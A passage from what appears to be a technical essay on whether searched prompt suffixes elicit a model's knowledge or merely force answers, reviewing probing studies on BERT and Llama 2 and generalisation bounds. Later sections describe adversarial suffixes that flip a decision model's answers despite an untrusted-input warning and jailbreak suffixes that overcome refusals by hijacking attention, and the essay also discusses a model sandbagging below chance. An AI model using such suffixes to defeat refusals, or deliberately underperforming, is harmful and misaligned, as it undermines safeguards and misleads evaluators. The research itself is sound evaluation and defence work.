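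Tuning a suffix to the answer key is a poor way to measure ability. The tester supplies the correct answer to every question, so a perfect score mostly reflects how good her search is. A universal suffix is more constrained, because the same string has to work for questions with different answers.

### How far short prompts can steer a model

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how often a search tuned to a single input succeeds. They borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. For a text x and a limit of k tokens, the reachable set is

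Rᵏ(x) = {y : some prompt of at most k tokens makes y the model's top choice after x}.

They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and chose a target for the next token after each one. Then they searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens to put in front of the passage, trying short prompts first and longer ones if those failed. For prompts of four or more tokens, they used greedy coordinate gradient.

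On all three models tested, the search could produce the token that really came next in Wikipedia more than 97% of the time. This is weak evidence that the models knew the text, because the search also worked for other targets. It could produce the 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time, and it reached 46% of targets picked at random from Falcon-7b's vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens. Among these random targets, unlikely tokens didn't need longer prompts than likely ones. A prompt of four tokens or fewer could sometimes make one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

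Bhargava and colleagues suggest that such control "illuminates untapped capabilities within LLMs". This seems doubtful, because a search that can produce wrong tokens as well as right ones shows how easily the output can be steered, even when it produces a right one. On a multiple-choice question, the option letters will normally be among the 75 most likely tokens. If these results carry over from Wikipedia passages to test questions, a tester who runs a separate search for each question can usually make the model output whichever letter she wants.

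Later work has found limits on which outputs suffixes can produce, mainly for longer outputs. Some of these limits follow from counting. If a model always picks the most likely next token, each prompt leads to one output. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V²⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens, so adding them to a given question can produce at most V²⁰ different outputs. There are V²¹ possible outputs of 21 tokens, so at most one in V of them is reachable.

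Soft tokens escape this argument because there are infinitely many of them. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that transformers can in principle produce any output from some continuous input, though the proof doesn't directly cover prompts made of real tokens. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) adds the realistic assumption that a model cannot distinguish inputs that are too close together. It proves that the longest output a prompt can produce then grows only in proportion to the prompt's length, even with soft tokens. Past a certain output length, the share of outputs that any prompt can reach falls exponentially. These limits don't rule out forcing an answer on a multiple-choice test, where the output is one letter.

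Ordinary prompts give much weaker control than prompts found by search. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, asked three small models for stories with a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and told them after each attempt how far off they were. Without examples, none of the models could reliably cover the whole scale within five turns, but two could when the request included five examples. Larger models did better, but even a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, asked once and without examples, missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking levels at random.

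*Controllable AI* (2026) describes most of the output range of the model Gemma3-4B as provably unreachable after five turns of correction. The proof applies only to the plain corrections that the experimenters allowed as prompts, so an optimised string might still reach those outputs.

People have trouble steering models too. In an experiment, *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) showed people a headline that a model had written and gave them five attempts to make the model reproduce it without using any of the headline's words. People did poorly across the five models tested, so someone who has only written prompts by hand could easily underestimate how much control an automatic search has over a single letter.

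### Balanced accuracy on a yes/no test

Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions, and the correct answer is yes on 70 of them. Without a suffix, a model gets half of those 70 and half of the other 30 right, so it scores 50%. The table compares three suffixes.

| | Right when the answer is yes (of 70) | Right when the answer is no (of 30) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 35 | 15 | 50% | 50% |
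| Always yes | 70 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
| Tilt towards yes | 56 | 6 | 62% | 50% |
| Elicitation | 56 | 24 | 80% | 80% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on questions grouped by their correct answer. The suffix that always produces yes scores 100% on questions whose answer is yes and 0% on those whose answer is no, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Its 20-point gain in ordinary accuracy comes entirely from the mix of yes and no questions.

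A model that cannot tell the questions apart has a balanced accuracy of 50%, however strongly it favors one answer. If it answers yes with probability q to every question, it gets a share q of the yes-questions right and 1 − q of the no-questions, which average to one half. When 70% of the questions are yes-questions, its ordinary accuracy is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which rises from 30% to 70% as q goes from 0 to 1. On a test with four options, the same reasoning gives a balanced accuracy of 25%.

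The tilted model and the elicited model both get 56 of the 70 yes-questions right, so those questions alone can't distinguish them. On the no-questions, the tilted model drops from 15 right to 6, while the elicited model improves to 24. With so few no-questions, luck affects the results somewhat, and a guesser's balanced accuracy on this test will typically be about five points above or below 50%.

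A balanced accuracy of 80% doesn't show that the ability was elicited rather than taught, because a model that had just learned the task from labelled examples could get the same results.

A suffix can also raise balanced accuracy just by shifting the model's log-odds by the same amount on every question. Suppose the log-odds of yes are +3 whenever the correct answer is yes and +1 whenever it is no. The model always says yes, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A suffix that subtracts 2 on every question brings the log-odds to +1 and −1, and the model then answers every question correctly.

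It makes more sense to count this as elicitation than as answer forcing, even though the suffix treats every question alike. The answers now depend on the questions, and a suffix that pushes every answer the same way cannot have supplied the differences between them. The model must already have held that information, but its answer prior was hiding it until the suffix cancelled that bias.

### A score below chance

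Suppose a sandbagging model scores 5% on 100 four-option questions, and each letter is the correct answer to 25 of them. Random guessing would produce a score this low less than once in eight million tests, so if all the model's answers were readable, it was almost certainly avoiding the correct ones.

A suffix then raises the score from 5% to 25%. The rise from such a low score suggests that the model has stopped avoiding correct answers, but it doesn't show that the suffix gives access to the model's knowledge, since guessing or always giving the same answer would also produce 25%. Balanced accuracy also rises from 5% to 25%, and this doesn't rule out forcing either. Forcing an answer can raise balanced accuracy to chance, though it can't be expected to raise it any higher.

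We can estimate how much ability the suffix has left hidden. Suppose the model knows the answer to some share of the questions, deliberately gets those wrong, and guesses on the rest. To score 5%, it must know the answer to 80% of the questions, because guessing on the other 20% earns 5 points. If it answered honestly, it would score 85%.

That estimate may be far too high, because avoiding the right answer can take less knowledge than finding it. If the model could recognise only one wrong option on each of those 80 questions, it could choose that option every time and still score 5%. If it answered honestly, it would guess among the other three options and score about 32%. A tester who sees the score rise from 5% to 25% can't tell whether the model's real level is nearer 32% or 85%.

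### Three hard cases

Adding the fixed string "Think step by step" to a question often raises a model's scores. This fits the definition of elicitation well because the model writes steps that suit the particular question, and those steps come from its own weights.

The size of the gain from step-by-step reasoning is less clear, because it depends on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues tested a commercial model, Qwen4-Max, on 398 competition maths problems. Asking for step-by-step reasoning added 2.7 points compared with asking for the answer alone, and 16.0 points compared with a stricter baseline, in which they began the answer for the model and let it write at most 16 more tokens. Most of the difference between the two gains arose because the model often reasoned in writing even when told not to. When asked for the answer alone, it wrote more than 16 tokens on 79% of the problems.

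A small gain can therefore mean that the baseline already includes most of what the suffix would elicit. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons and found that only four restricted the direct answer in any way. *From Grind to Grasp* defines a capability relative to a budget of work. By that definition, what a model can do in 16 tokens and what it can do in 200 are separate things to measure, and researchers who claim elicitation should specify which one they mean.

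A suffix that names the subject area, such as "This is a chemistry question", is harder to classify. Often it only tells the model how to read the question. Donoway and colleagues note that "What is 2 + 2?" has several reasonable replies, including "4" and "a simple addition problem", and that one example may be enough to show which kind the tester wants. The model could already give either reply, so this is elicitation. But if a question asks what a mole is, the word "chemistry" determines the answer, so a correct answer is partly due to the suffix.

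A suffix that names a subject can also bias the answer. The answer to the native-language questions in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark is usually "French", so a suffix that mentioned France would probably raise the score even if the model knew nothing about the people. If the suffix also makes the model start calling people with other native languages French speakers, it is forcing the answer.

Finally, a suffix may stop a model from refusing. *MultiLoKo* reports that chat models sometimes refused harmless questions, for instance because a question concerned someone under 18. If a model writes out the correct answer once a suffix has stopped it from refusing, the knowledge was very likely already in the model.

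With multiple-choice questions, the tester has to allow for guessing. Suppose a model scores 45% on 100 four-option questions because it refuses 40 and gets 45 of the other 60 right. A suffix then stops the refusals. If the model only guesses on those 40 questions, it gains about 10 marks and scores about 55%. If it does as well on them as on the rest, it gains 30 marks and scores 75%. The tester should therefore compare its score on those 40 questions with the 25% expected from guessing, not with the zero it scored by refusing.

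## Does success on unseen questions rule out forcing?

A tester who thinks a suffix has elicited an ability will usually try it on held-out questions. If the score rises there too, she can argue that the extra correct answers must come from the model, because the suffix is one short string, fixed before the model saw those questions, and cannot contain a separate answer to each of them.

Success on unseen questions rules out memorised answers but not answer forcing. A suffix that makes "C" more likely on every question will also raise the score on new questions if C is often correct there.

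### How much twenty tokens can hold

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token in a suffix can carry log₂ 32,000, or about 14.97, bits of information. A 20-token suffix can therefore hold about 299 bits. The answer to a four-option question takes two bits, so the suffix could store at most 149 answers. The practical limit must be far lower, because the search would have to find the right string and the model would have to decode it.

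A suffix can also match the training answers by luck. Suppose each possible suffix made the model give its own set of random answers. There are about 2²⁹⁹ suffixes, so on 1,000 four-option questions the best one would get about 55% right. If greedy coordinate gradient chose its 256,000 candidates at random, the best of those would score about 31%. On new questions, both suffixes would fall back to about 25%.

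### From training accuracy to true accuracy

We can put a limit on this kind of luck. Let a suffix's true accuracy be its accuracy over all the questions that a source could supply, and suppose the tester draws N questions from that source independently. For a suffix that she fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives

probability that measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy by more than ε ≤ exp(−2Nε²).

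If she searches on the same N questions, she could end up with any of the Vᴷ suffixes of K tokens from a vocabulary of size V. The probability that at least one of them exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most Vᴷ times as large. Setting this to a small value δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √((K ln V + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the suffix's training accuracy is at most ε above its true accuracy, no matter how she searched for it. For a suffix fixed in advance, the K ln V term disappears. The table uses K = 20, V = 32,000 and δ = 0.05.

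| Number of questions | Largest gap if she searched on them | Largest gap if she held them out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No useful limit | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 32 points | 4 points |
| 10,000 | 10 points | 1 point |

Held-out questions are far more efficient. To get the same four-point guarantee from training questions alone, she would need about 70,000 of them.

The formula also applies to choosing a suffix on a development set. If she uses 1,000 fresh questions to pick the best of ten finished suffixes, ln 10 replaces K ln V, and the limit is about five points. Picking from a short list therefore does little harm compared with searching through every possible string.

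These limits describe the worst case, and actual gaps are often much smaller. The formula gives no useful limit for a search on 25 requests, yet the success rate of Zou and colleagues' suffixes fell by only two to four percentage points on new requests.

### Bounds for real prompts

*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applied this formula to prompts for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, CLIP's test error with hand-written descriptions was 25.6%, and the formula guaranteed that it would be at most 44.8%.

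A refinement called a PAC-Bayes bound then lowered this to 31.9%. It essentially replaces K ln V with −ln P(s), where P(s) is the probability a language model gives to the prompt s. A prompt in ordinary English gets a tighter guarantee than gibberish of the same length, because there are far fewer ordinary sentences than possible strings.

The refinement helped with searched prompts too. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the search found descriptions with a training error of 14.2% and a test error of 18.0%, and the bound was 26.6%. Akinwande and colleagues also replaced some of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on both training and test images fell as they replaced more labels, so the search could not find prompts that memorised the false labels.

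They point out that their bounds depend on CLIP already being able to classify the images well under some prompt, and that the bounds do not explain this ability. Their experiments also provide no direct evidence about language models.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, note that the earlier bounds give no useful limit below about 1,000 examples. To improve on those bounds, they described the task to a language model before using it to measure how probable the prompt was, which makes prompts suited to the task more probable.

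They tested this on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had to say whether online comments were hate speech, using at most 160 examples per prompt. When they searched for the prompt with the best bound, they found "Is this hate speech?" Its test error was 11.2%, but the upper bound on its error was 46.8%, so the guarantee was barely better than random guessing even though the prompt worked well.

A search that optimized only training accuracy produced a much longer prompt. It had a lower training error than the short prompt (8.7% compared with 13.1%) but a higher test error (14.1%). The difference is small and comes from a single task, but it is what we would expect if the longer prompt had overfit its training examples.

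Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, ignoring smaller factors, and that this number is both sufficient and necessary. Their result applies to prompts made of real tokens. Soft prompts can, in theory, make a model memorise an entire finite dataset.

Another of their theorems describes a form of answer forcing. When a prompt is much longer than the task, a transformer will, with high probability, copy one answer from the prompt and give it to every question that has the same length and last token. If that answer is often correct, the prompt will do well on new questions too.

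### What new questions have in common with old ones

All these bounds apply to new questions from the same source as the training questions. A suffix that exploits a pattern in that source will therefore succeed on the new questions too, whether or not the model has the ability.

If C is the correct answer to 40% of both the training and the held-out questions, a suffix that makes the model always answer C scores 40% on both sets, so it generalises perfectly. Specifying which of four letters to favour takes only two of the suffix's 299 bits.

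A suffix could also make the model follow a simple rule that the search found in the training answers, such as choosing the longest option. That rule too would carry over to held-out questions written by the same people.

### The dispute over what BERT knows

Researchers argued over this problem in 2020 and 2021 while studying how many facts BERT had learned. They used LAMA, the benchmark Jiang and colleagues had used to compare phrasings. It has up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth or a product's manufacturer.

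Shin and colleagues used their search, AutoPrompt, to find a separate string of five or seven tokens for each relation, and placed it between the subject of the fact and the blank for the answer. They searched on up to 1,000 facts per relation and kept these facts out of the test. They concluded from the higher scores that BERT "contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated".

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, re-scored the published five-token strings and got 42.2%, compared with 31.1% for the hand-written prompts. Their own method, OptiPrompt, which uses soft tokens instead of real ones, reached 48.6%. They then asked whether these gains meant that BERT stored more facts.

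Zhong and colleagues found that they could predict many test facts from the training facts without using a language model. Keeping the two sets separate had seemed enough to prevent this, because learning that Dante was born in Florence should tell you nothing about where John Donne was born.

Always giving the most common training answer for each relation scored 17.3%. (The 22.0% quoted earlier came from using the most common answers in the test itself.) A naive Bayes classifier, which also counts how often each word in a subject's name goes with each answer, scored 24.6%. It did especially well on manufacturers, scoring 62.0%, because it could learn from other Chevrolet models who makes the Chevrolet Impala. It also learned that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

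A short string can encode some of these patterns. Five tokens from BERT's vocabulary of about 29,000 can hold 74 bits, and specifying any one word in that vocabulary takes only 15.

### "Facts" from a network that knows nothing

To see whether prompts exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues ran the searches on a network with BERT's design but random weights. This network had not been trained on any text, so any correct answers had to come from the training facts. On a slightly smaller version of LAMA, OptiPrompt got 19.9% right with the random network and 50.8% with the real BERT. Nearly all of the random network's correct answers were the most common training answer for the relation. It scored 60.1% on native languages by answering "French" and 72.3% on continents by answering "Antarctica".

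AutoPrompt scored zero on the random network, but Zhong and colleagues think that network was too hard to optimise, so the score does not rule out forcing. On the real BERT, AutoPrompt's strings for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. The string for the position a person held was "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", and with it BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test. Shin and colleagues banned proper nouns and known answers from the strings, but the ban did not exclude "consecrated".

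Adding one word to a prompt can greatly change how often a model gives a particular answer. BERT answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time with the hand-written prompt "has the position of", but 50.9% of the time with "has the position of a", a phrasing from Jiang and colleagues' collection. Only 27.3% of the people in the test were bishops.

### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues also divided the test facts into easy and hard ones. A fact was easy if the naive Bayes classifier could predict it, or if either of two versions of BERT could after training on the same facts. One version started with entirely random weights and the other with random embeddings. About 31% of the facts were easy.

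| Prompt | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points over the hand-written prompts on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones. Given how many easy and hard facts each relation has, about 85% of its overall gain came from the easy ones.

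The results for single relations reveal more than the averages. On musical genres, AutoPrompt raised accuracy from 0.8% to 55.3%, but always answering "jazz" would have scored about the same, so the gain may not reflect elicitation. On the hard genre facts, accuracy was 0.3% with either prompt.

The string raised BERT's overall accuracy on native languages from 72.2% to 79.7%. But it lowered accuracy on the hard facts, which concern people whose native language couldn't be guessed from the training data, from 64.4% to 48.9%.

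On the citizenship relation, AutoPrompt raised accuracy on the hard facts from zero to 43.1%, which accounts for more than two fifths of its average gain on hard facts. The hand-written prompt was "is [blank] citizen", which calls for an adjective such as "Norwegian", but the answer key had "Norway". At least part of the gain therefore probably came from correcting the answer format.

OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on the hard facts is better evidence of recall. With OptiPrompt, BERT correctly answered that the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo and the Canadian prime minister William Lyon Mackenzie King in Ottawa. With AutoPrompt, it answered Copenhagen and Montreal. The most common answer in the training data was London. Zhong and colleagues conclude that OptiPrompt is better than the earlier methods both at learning from the training facts and at eliciting what BERT knows.

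The division into easy and hard is only a rough guide, as they acknowledge. Some hard facts may follow from patterns that their three models missed. BERT may also know many of the easy facts, so a correct answer to an easy question isn't necessarily a guess. With the hand-written prompts, which weren't fitted to the training data, BERT got 41.5% of the easy facts right.

### A test with uniform answers

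In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a different test set, WIKI-UNI, with about 70,000 facts covering the same 41 relations. Every possible answer to a relation is correct equally often. They grouped facts by answer, discarded the groups smaller than the median, and cut the rest down to the median size.

With the hand-written prompts, the larger version of BERT got 30.36% of the LAMA facts right, but only 16.47% of those in WIKI-UNI. It gave a similar mix of answers on both tests. In WIKI-UNI, the five most common correct answers to each relation covered only 7.8% of the facts, yet BERT's five most frequent answers made up 52% of its predictions.

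Cao and colleagues traced these favourites to the prompts by replacing the subject with a blank, leaving prompts like "[blank] was born in [blank]". For more than half of the relations, how often BERT gave each answer on WIKI-UNI correlated above 0.6 with the probability it gave that answer without a subject. They describe BERT's method as guided guessing, in which the prompt suggests the likely answers and the subject moderately influences the choice.

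They then compared these no-subject probabilities with the distribution of correct answers in LAMA, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The hand-written prompts matched worst, with a divergence of 12.27. AutoPrompt's strings had a divergence of 10.27 and scored 40.36%, and Jiang and colleagues' phrasings were close behind on both. Cao and colleagues conclude that "better" prompts are those whose no-subject probabilities fit the test, not those that retrieve more facts.

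One of their examples tests BERT on where people worked. BERT got 11.0% right with "used to work in" and 40.3% with "was born in". The second phrase is about the wrong fact, but it makes BERT favour answers that are much closer to those in the test.

### How much recall was left?

Both teams agree that scores from searched prompts overstate what BERT knows. Cao and colleagues go further and argue that models like BERT aren't reliable sources of facts when questioned this way, whereas Zhong and colleagues still find signs of real recall.

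Even after the fall from 30.36% to 16.47%, BERT must have been using the subjects, because always giving the same answer to a relation would score under 2% on WIKI-UNI. Part of the fall may have happened because BERT had read less about the facts behind less common answers, which WIKI-UNI weights as heavily as common ones. The prompts were hand-written, so the fall also doesn't measure how much of AutoPrompt's gain came from forcing.

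A lower KL divergence is also hard to interpret, because it can result from fixing the answer format as well as from forcing. A prompt that makes BERT name countries instead of nationalities will bring its answers closer to the answer key even if it favours no particular country. For citizenship, replacing the hand-written phrase with "returned to" lowered the divergence from 24.67 to 6.32 and raised accuracy from zero to 43.6%. Some of that improvement probably came from fixing the format.

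Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) removed much of this ambiguity in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* by restricting the model to answers of the right kind, such as cities for a place of birth. They ran all the prompts on both tests. The last column of the table gives the LAMA score for always choosing the answer the prompt favours when the subject is blank.

| Prompt | LAMA | WIKI-UNI | Prompt's favourite answer, on LAMA |
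|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 37.1% | 20.0% | 5.2% |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9% | 20.6% | 13.5% |
| OptiPrompt | 49.4% | 23.1% | 16.5% |

AutoPrompt's advantage over the hand-written prompts falls from 6.8 points on LAMA to 0.6 on WIKI-UNI. On the larger BERT and on RoBERTa, it scores slightly lower than the hand-written prompts on WIKI-UNI. OptiPrompt's advantage on WIKI-UNI is about three points, a quarter of its advantage on LAMA.

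Together with the results on easy and hard facts, these figures suggest that most of AutoPrompt's gain came from answer forcing. But they also support Zhong and colleagues' view that BERT knows some facts. With hand-written prompts, BERT answered about a fifth of the WIKI-UNI questions correctly, while the prompts' favourite answers would have scored about 1%.

Xu and colleagues also found that the prompts' bias hid some of BERT's knowledge. They recorded BERT's internal state with the subject left blank and subtracted it from the state with the subject present. With the hand-written prompts, this raised accuracy from 20.0% to 24.2% on WIKI-UNI, where all answers were equally common, and lowered it from 37.1% to 32.4% on LAMA, where the bias happened to match the answer key. After this correction, all the prompts had similar scores on each test.

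Another search might still elicit more than these did. AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt learned from training facts in which some answers were much more common than others. This rewarded forcing, and Shin and colleagues themselves suggest rebalancing the training data. A search on balanced facts would gain less from favouring one answer. It could still learn that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala, because balancing the answers doesn't remove the clues in the names. The few points that OptiPrompt keeps on WIKI-UNI could therefore come from either elicitation or teaching.

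The dispute did not end in general agreement. Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) wrote in their survey, *Give Me the Facts!*, that it remained unclear whether optimised prompts scored better because they leaked new knowledge into the models.

### Recall in newer models

BERT is small by current standards, with 110 million parameters in the version that Shin and colleagues used. Xu and colleagues repeated part of their study on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. With hand-written prompts, it scored 51.9% on LAMA and 27.5% on WIKI-UNI. Removing the prompts' bias lowered the LAMA score to 48.4% and raised the WIKI-UNI score to 31.9%. The larger model therefore answered more questions correctly than BERT, but prompt bias still distorted its scores. Xu and colleagues did not test searched strings on Llama 2.

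More recent work supports the idea that models know facts they fail to produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot recall, a difference that an accuracy score doesn't show. It finds that recall is the main bottleneck for the most advanced models, and that recall gets worse when a question differs from the way the fact appeared in training. The right prompt may therefore bring out facts that seem to be missing.

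This makes elicitation more plausible in general, but a tester still has to show that a particular prompt elicited an ability. *Inside-Out* (2025) looks for hidden facts by training a small classifier on a model's internal states to recognise correct answers. It uses 2,000 training questions, filtered to share no facts with the test. Shin and colleagues took a similar precaution, but Zhong and colleagues' results show that it isn't enough by itself, because a classifier could still learn which answers are usually correct.

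*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) controls for this more directly. It gives a model the first token of the correct answer and tests whether the model can complete the rest. It also tests the model with the first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and were equally probable beforehand. If the model were only completing whatever it received, it should finish the wrong answers about as readily as the right one. The method doesn't work for multiple-choice letters, because giving the model the letter leaves it nothing to recall.

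## What does a suffix change in the model's behaviour?

A score doesn't show how a suffix works, even when it comes from held-out questions. Some researchers have examined which words in a suffix matter, and others have traced the suffix's effects inside the model. Most of this work concerns suffixes that make models answer wrongly or comply with requests they should refuse. It is still relevant to measuring ability, because much the same searches are used to find suffixes that elicit ability.

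### A push towards "no"

The clearest case of answer forcing comes from Jev, the model that *FlipJev* attacked. Jev is a typed decision model, which means it returns a probability for each fixed answer option instead of writing text. A developer gives it a question with those options, such as "Is this news text about sports?", and puts the document in a separate field.

For each of the nine datasets, the researchers searched for a suffix using ten documents and tested it on 24 or 30 others. They used only documents for which yes was the correct answer and Jev gave it a probability of at least 0.8. The suffixes changed 43% of these confident, correct answers to no. The share ranged from 10% on news articles and on scientific abstracts to 67% on patents.

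The researchers barred the search from using words that named the subject of the question, so the suffixes could not change the correct answer. One suffix also worked on unrelated questions. Although the search found it using full-length scientific papers and a question about computer science, it flipped the model's answers for 90% to 100% of the documents in five other datasets, including sports news and chemical patents. The other suffixes transferred less well, and the average across all 72 pairings of a suffix with another dataset was 18%.

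Counting only flipped answers understates how widely the suffixes shifted Jev's probabilities towards "no". Jev's average probability of "no" was between 0.01 and 0.09 without a suffix, depending on the dataset, and between 0.36 and 0.55 with one. On the scientific abstracts it rose to 0.42, although only 10% of the answers changed.

### Words that matter and words that don't

Jev might have been obeying the suffix as an instruction, or reacting to a pattern of words regardless of what they asked for. Five common plain instructions to give the wrong answer flipped Jev's answer on none of the 264 documents.

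They then altered the suffixes and tested each version on the same documents. In this second run, the original suffixes flipped 122 documents.

| Version of the suffix | Documents flipped |
|---|---|
| Original | 46% |
| Without the word "question" | 4% |
| With the word for the negative answer replaced by its opposite | 3% |
| Without the word for the negative answer | 0% |
| Only the word for the negative answer | 0% |
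| Same tokens in random order | 0% |

The effect therefore requires particular words in a particular order. The result for the opposite word is harder to interpret than the others, because Jev was already answering yes to every document and a push towards yes would not have been visible.

The researchers added a sentence to the question telling Jev to treat the document as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it. The number of documents the suffixes flipped rose from 122 to 155, although the warning should have weakened the suffixes if they worked as instructions. The effect varied by dataset. The suffixes now flipped at least 29 of the 30 documents in each of five datasets, but the total across the other four fell from 42 to 7.

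The researchers attribute the rise to words that the warning happened to share with the suffixes. On a set of encyclopedia entries, the suffix without the word "question" flipped no documents by itself, but it flipped all 30 when the warning, which contains that word, was added. They conclude that Jev was reacting to a surface pattern. This explanation is convincing for the five datasets where the warning made things worse, but less so for the four where it helped.

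Jev also answered each question in a second format, as a choice between named options. On the same five datasets, the yes/no suffixes changed none of the 150 choice answers. A search aimed at the choice format on two of the datasets found suffixes that flipped 22 of 60 choice answers but only 2 of 60 yes/no answers. A suffix that changed what Jev took the document to be about should have changed both answers, so these suffixes seem to have acted on only one way of answering. The separation was not complete, since on the other four datasets the yes/no suffixes also changed between 13% and 46% of the choice answers.

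### When the same push raises a score

The suffixes lowered Jev's accuracy because they shifted its answers toward "no", and the correct answer to every question was "yes". On a test where most correct answers are "no", the same shift could look like an improvement.

Suppose a test has 100 documents, and the correct answer is yes for 10 of them and no for 90. A model answers yes to all 10 of the yes documents and to 30 of the no documents, so its accuracy is 70%. A suffix then changes 40% of its yes answers to no, regardless of the document. The model loses 4 correct answers and gains 12, so its accuracy rises to 78%, but its balanced accuracy falls from 83% to 70%.

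A suffix of this kind raises the score whenever more of the model's yes answers are wrong than right. We can only infer whether Jev's suffixes would do this, because the researchers did not test them on documents whose correct answer was no. If Jev rarely answers yes to such documents, there is little to gain. If it answers yes to them with low confidence, those mistakes may flip more easily than its correct answers, and the gain would be larger than in the example.

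### The last positions before the answer

Jev's developer gives no access to the model's internals, but researchers can trace how suffixes act inside open models. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) did this for suffixes that overcome refusals, in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They used greedy coordinate gradient to find 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small chat model, optimising each on a single harmful request, and then tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%. This spread let them compare more universal suffixes with less universal ones.

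A few fixed tokens between the suffix and the model's reply mark the end of the user's message and the start of the answer. The model carries information from earlier tokens to these through a mechanism called attention. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens, almost all of the successful attacks they tested failed. Blocking it from the suffix to other parts of the text only occasionally made the attacks fail.

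The reverse test used 300 pairs of prompts with the same request, one with a suffix that worked and one with a suffix that failed. Copying what attention delivered to the fixed tokens in the successful prompt into the failed one made the failed attack succeed in most cases.

To compare the influence of different parts of the prompt, they defined a dominance score. Let c be what one part of the prompt contributes at the last position before the reply, and t the total that attention delivers there. Both are lists of numbers, and the score is

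dominance = (c · t) / (t · t),

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The scores of all the parts add up to 1.

In the upper half of the model's layers, the searched suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other texts in the same place, including hand-written attacks. In successful attacks, the contribution of the harmful request almost disappeared. More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest.

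This looks like forcing, because the suffixes that work on the most requests leave the request with the least influence. But when the reply is long, the model can draw on the request again each time it writes a new token. The successful replies did use the request, since Ben-Tov and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a classifier judged that the reply gave useful information about what the user had asked.

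In a multiple-choice test, the model picks its letter at exactly the position that these suffixes dominate and cannot correct it afterwards, so an equally dominant suffix would be more worrying there. This is an inference from suffixes that overcome refusals, and a suffix that a tester finds by searching for correct letters may act differently.

Answering ordinary questions also seems to depend little on the attention links that these suffixes use. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the strongest 1% of the links from the user's message to the fixed tokens and reduced each to a tenth of its strength. The attacks' success rate on Gemma fell from 60% to 9%, while the model's accuracy on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test fell by only one percentage point.

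### Suffixes that fix the style of an answer

A suffix can have the same effect on every prompt and still leave the content of the answer to the model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this with harmless examples in *Unleashing the Unseen*. They collected answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts, had a model rewrite them as poems or point-by-point lists, and searched for one suffix for each style. On 500 unseen prompts, human checkers found the intended style in 87% of Llama 2's answers with either suffix. For Mistral, the figures were 74% for poems and 89% for lists.

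Zhao and colleagues argue that such suffixes represent features, meaning properties that the model responds to regardless of the rest of the prompt. Some suffixes they found by searching for harmful replies also imposed a style. One, made of soft tokens, led the model to answer with a program in BASIC, an old programming language. When asked for three tips for staying healthy, the model still addressed the question, writing program lines that recommended a varied diet.

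They also measured how much each suffix affected the model's final internal state, from which it computes the next token. They correlated the state for the combined prompt and suffix with the state for the prompt alone and with the state for the suffix alone. The table gives these correlations for Llama 2 on harmful requests. The two style suffixes in the table consist of soft tokens.

| Suffix | Correlation with the prompt alone | Correlation with the suffix alone |
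|---|---|---|
| Twenty exclamation marks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Searched for the particular request | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Poem style | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| List style | 0.47 | 0.78 |

The list suffix overcame refusals on 99.4% of 520 harmful requests, although the search for it had used only harmless examples. The poem suffix did so on only 3.8%. In this comparison, the suffix with more influence on the final state also overcame more refusals.

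For the BASIC suffix, Zhao and colleagues report that the model's final state before the reply has a correlation above 0.8 with its state for the suffix alone and below 0.3 with its state for the prompt alone. The health tips show that the question still affected the reply. This is possible even with these correlations because the final state determines only how the reply begins, and many replies in the same style begin alike.

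### What predicts success on other requests

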